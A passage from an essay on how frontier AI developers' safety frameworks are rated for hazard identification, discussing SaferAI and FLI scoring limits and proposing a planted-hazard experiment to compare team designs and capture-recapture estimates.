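- xAI had no process specifically for unknown risks.

SaferAI uses a more detailed scoring system, with 65 criteria in its July 2025 ratings. A score of 0% meant that a framework didn't mention the subject of a criterion, and 100% meant exemplary practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who all work at SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria to assess the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks.

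A developer could find 200 hazards, keep the register confidential and score badly under a system that grades published documents. Another could score well by describing its workshops clearly, even if it held only one unproductive meeting a year. The low scores on risk identification in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* show that most companies describe the work poorly, but they can't establish whether the companies also do it poorly.

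The ratings also do not independently confirm each other. The Future of Life Institute draws on SaferAI's evidence and uses its indicators for safety frameworks, although the Institute's own reviewers assign the grades. If both organisations rate a company as weak at identifying risks, that is partly because they looked for the same things in the same documents.

The ratings are still useful because companies can be held only to promises they have made, and Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly treat frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. But developers could give raters better information without revealing dangerous details. They could publish how many hazards each of two teams found, how many both teams found and how many were screened out, and let an auditor check these numbers against the hazard registers.

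### Comparing the designs directly

A fair comparison requires a system whose hazards someone already knows. An outside organisation could invent a coding agent, write its design documents, permissions and test plans, and plant 40 hazards in them. Some would clearly belong to one specialty, such as a filter that fails in certain languages. Others would fall between specialties, such as a test environment that every team assumes another team is monitoring.

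The organisation would then recruit 12 groups of eight people, each with the same mix of specialists. Everyone would work for 12 hours, so each group would use 96 hours in total, the average for a hospital FMEA. Four groups would split into pairs, one pair each for misuse, security, reliability and catastrophic risk, and the pairs would hand in separate lists. Another four would work together throughout. The last four would spend two hours together on a first pass to select hazards, then ten hours in pairs studying them. The experiment would take 1,152 hours of participants' time.

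The organisers could measure breadth by counting the planted hazards that each group found. To measure depth, they could ask testers who had seen only a group's written entries to build tests from them, then check whether the tests caught the hazards. A vague entry about infrastructure would count towards breadth, but tests built from it would probably miss the hazard. The organisers should also record which hazards each group found and then screened out, because a first pass that discards the important hazards is of little use.

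If the groups that worked together found more hazards but their entries led to fewer working tests, breadth would indeed reduce depth. The case for a quick screen would be strong if the groups with a short first pass did well on both measures. Having four groups for each design matters because two teams doing the same job can differ greatly, as the antibiotics trial showed. With only one group per design, the organisers might credit the method for results that came from having a good team.

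The organisers could plant only hazards they had imagined, so the experiment would reveal little about new ones. It would, however, be a good test of capture-recapture. They could give some groups a shared taxonomy, estimate the number of planted hazards from the overlap between pairs of groups, and compare the estimates with the true number. If groups with a taxonomy repeatedly gave estimates of about 30 when there were 40, developers would have some idea how much to distrust a high overlap in their own registers as a sign that few hazards had been missed.
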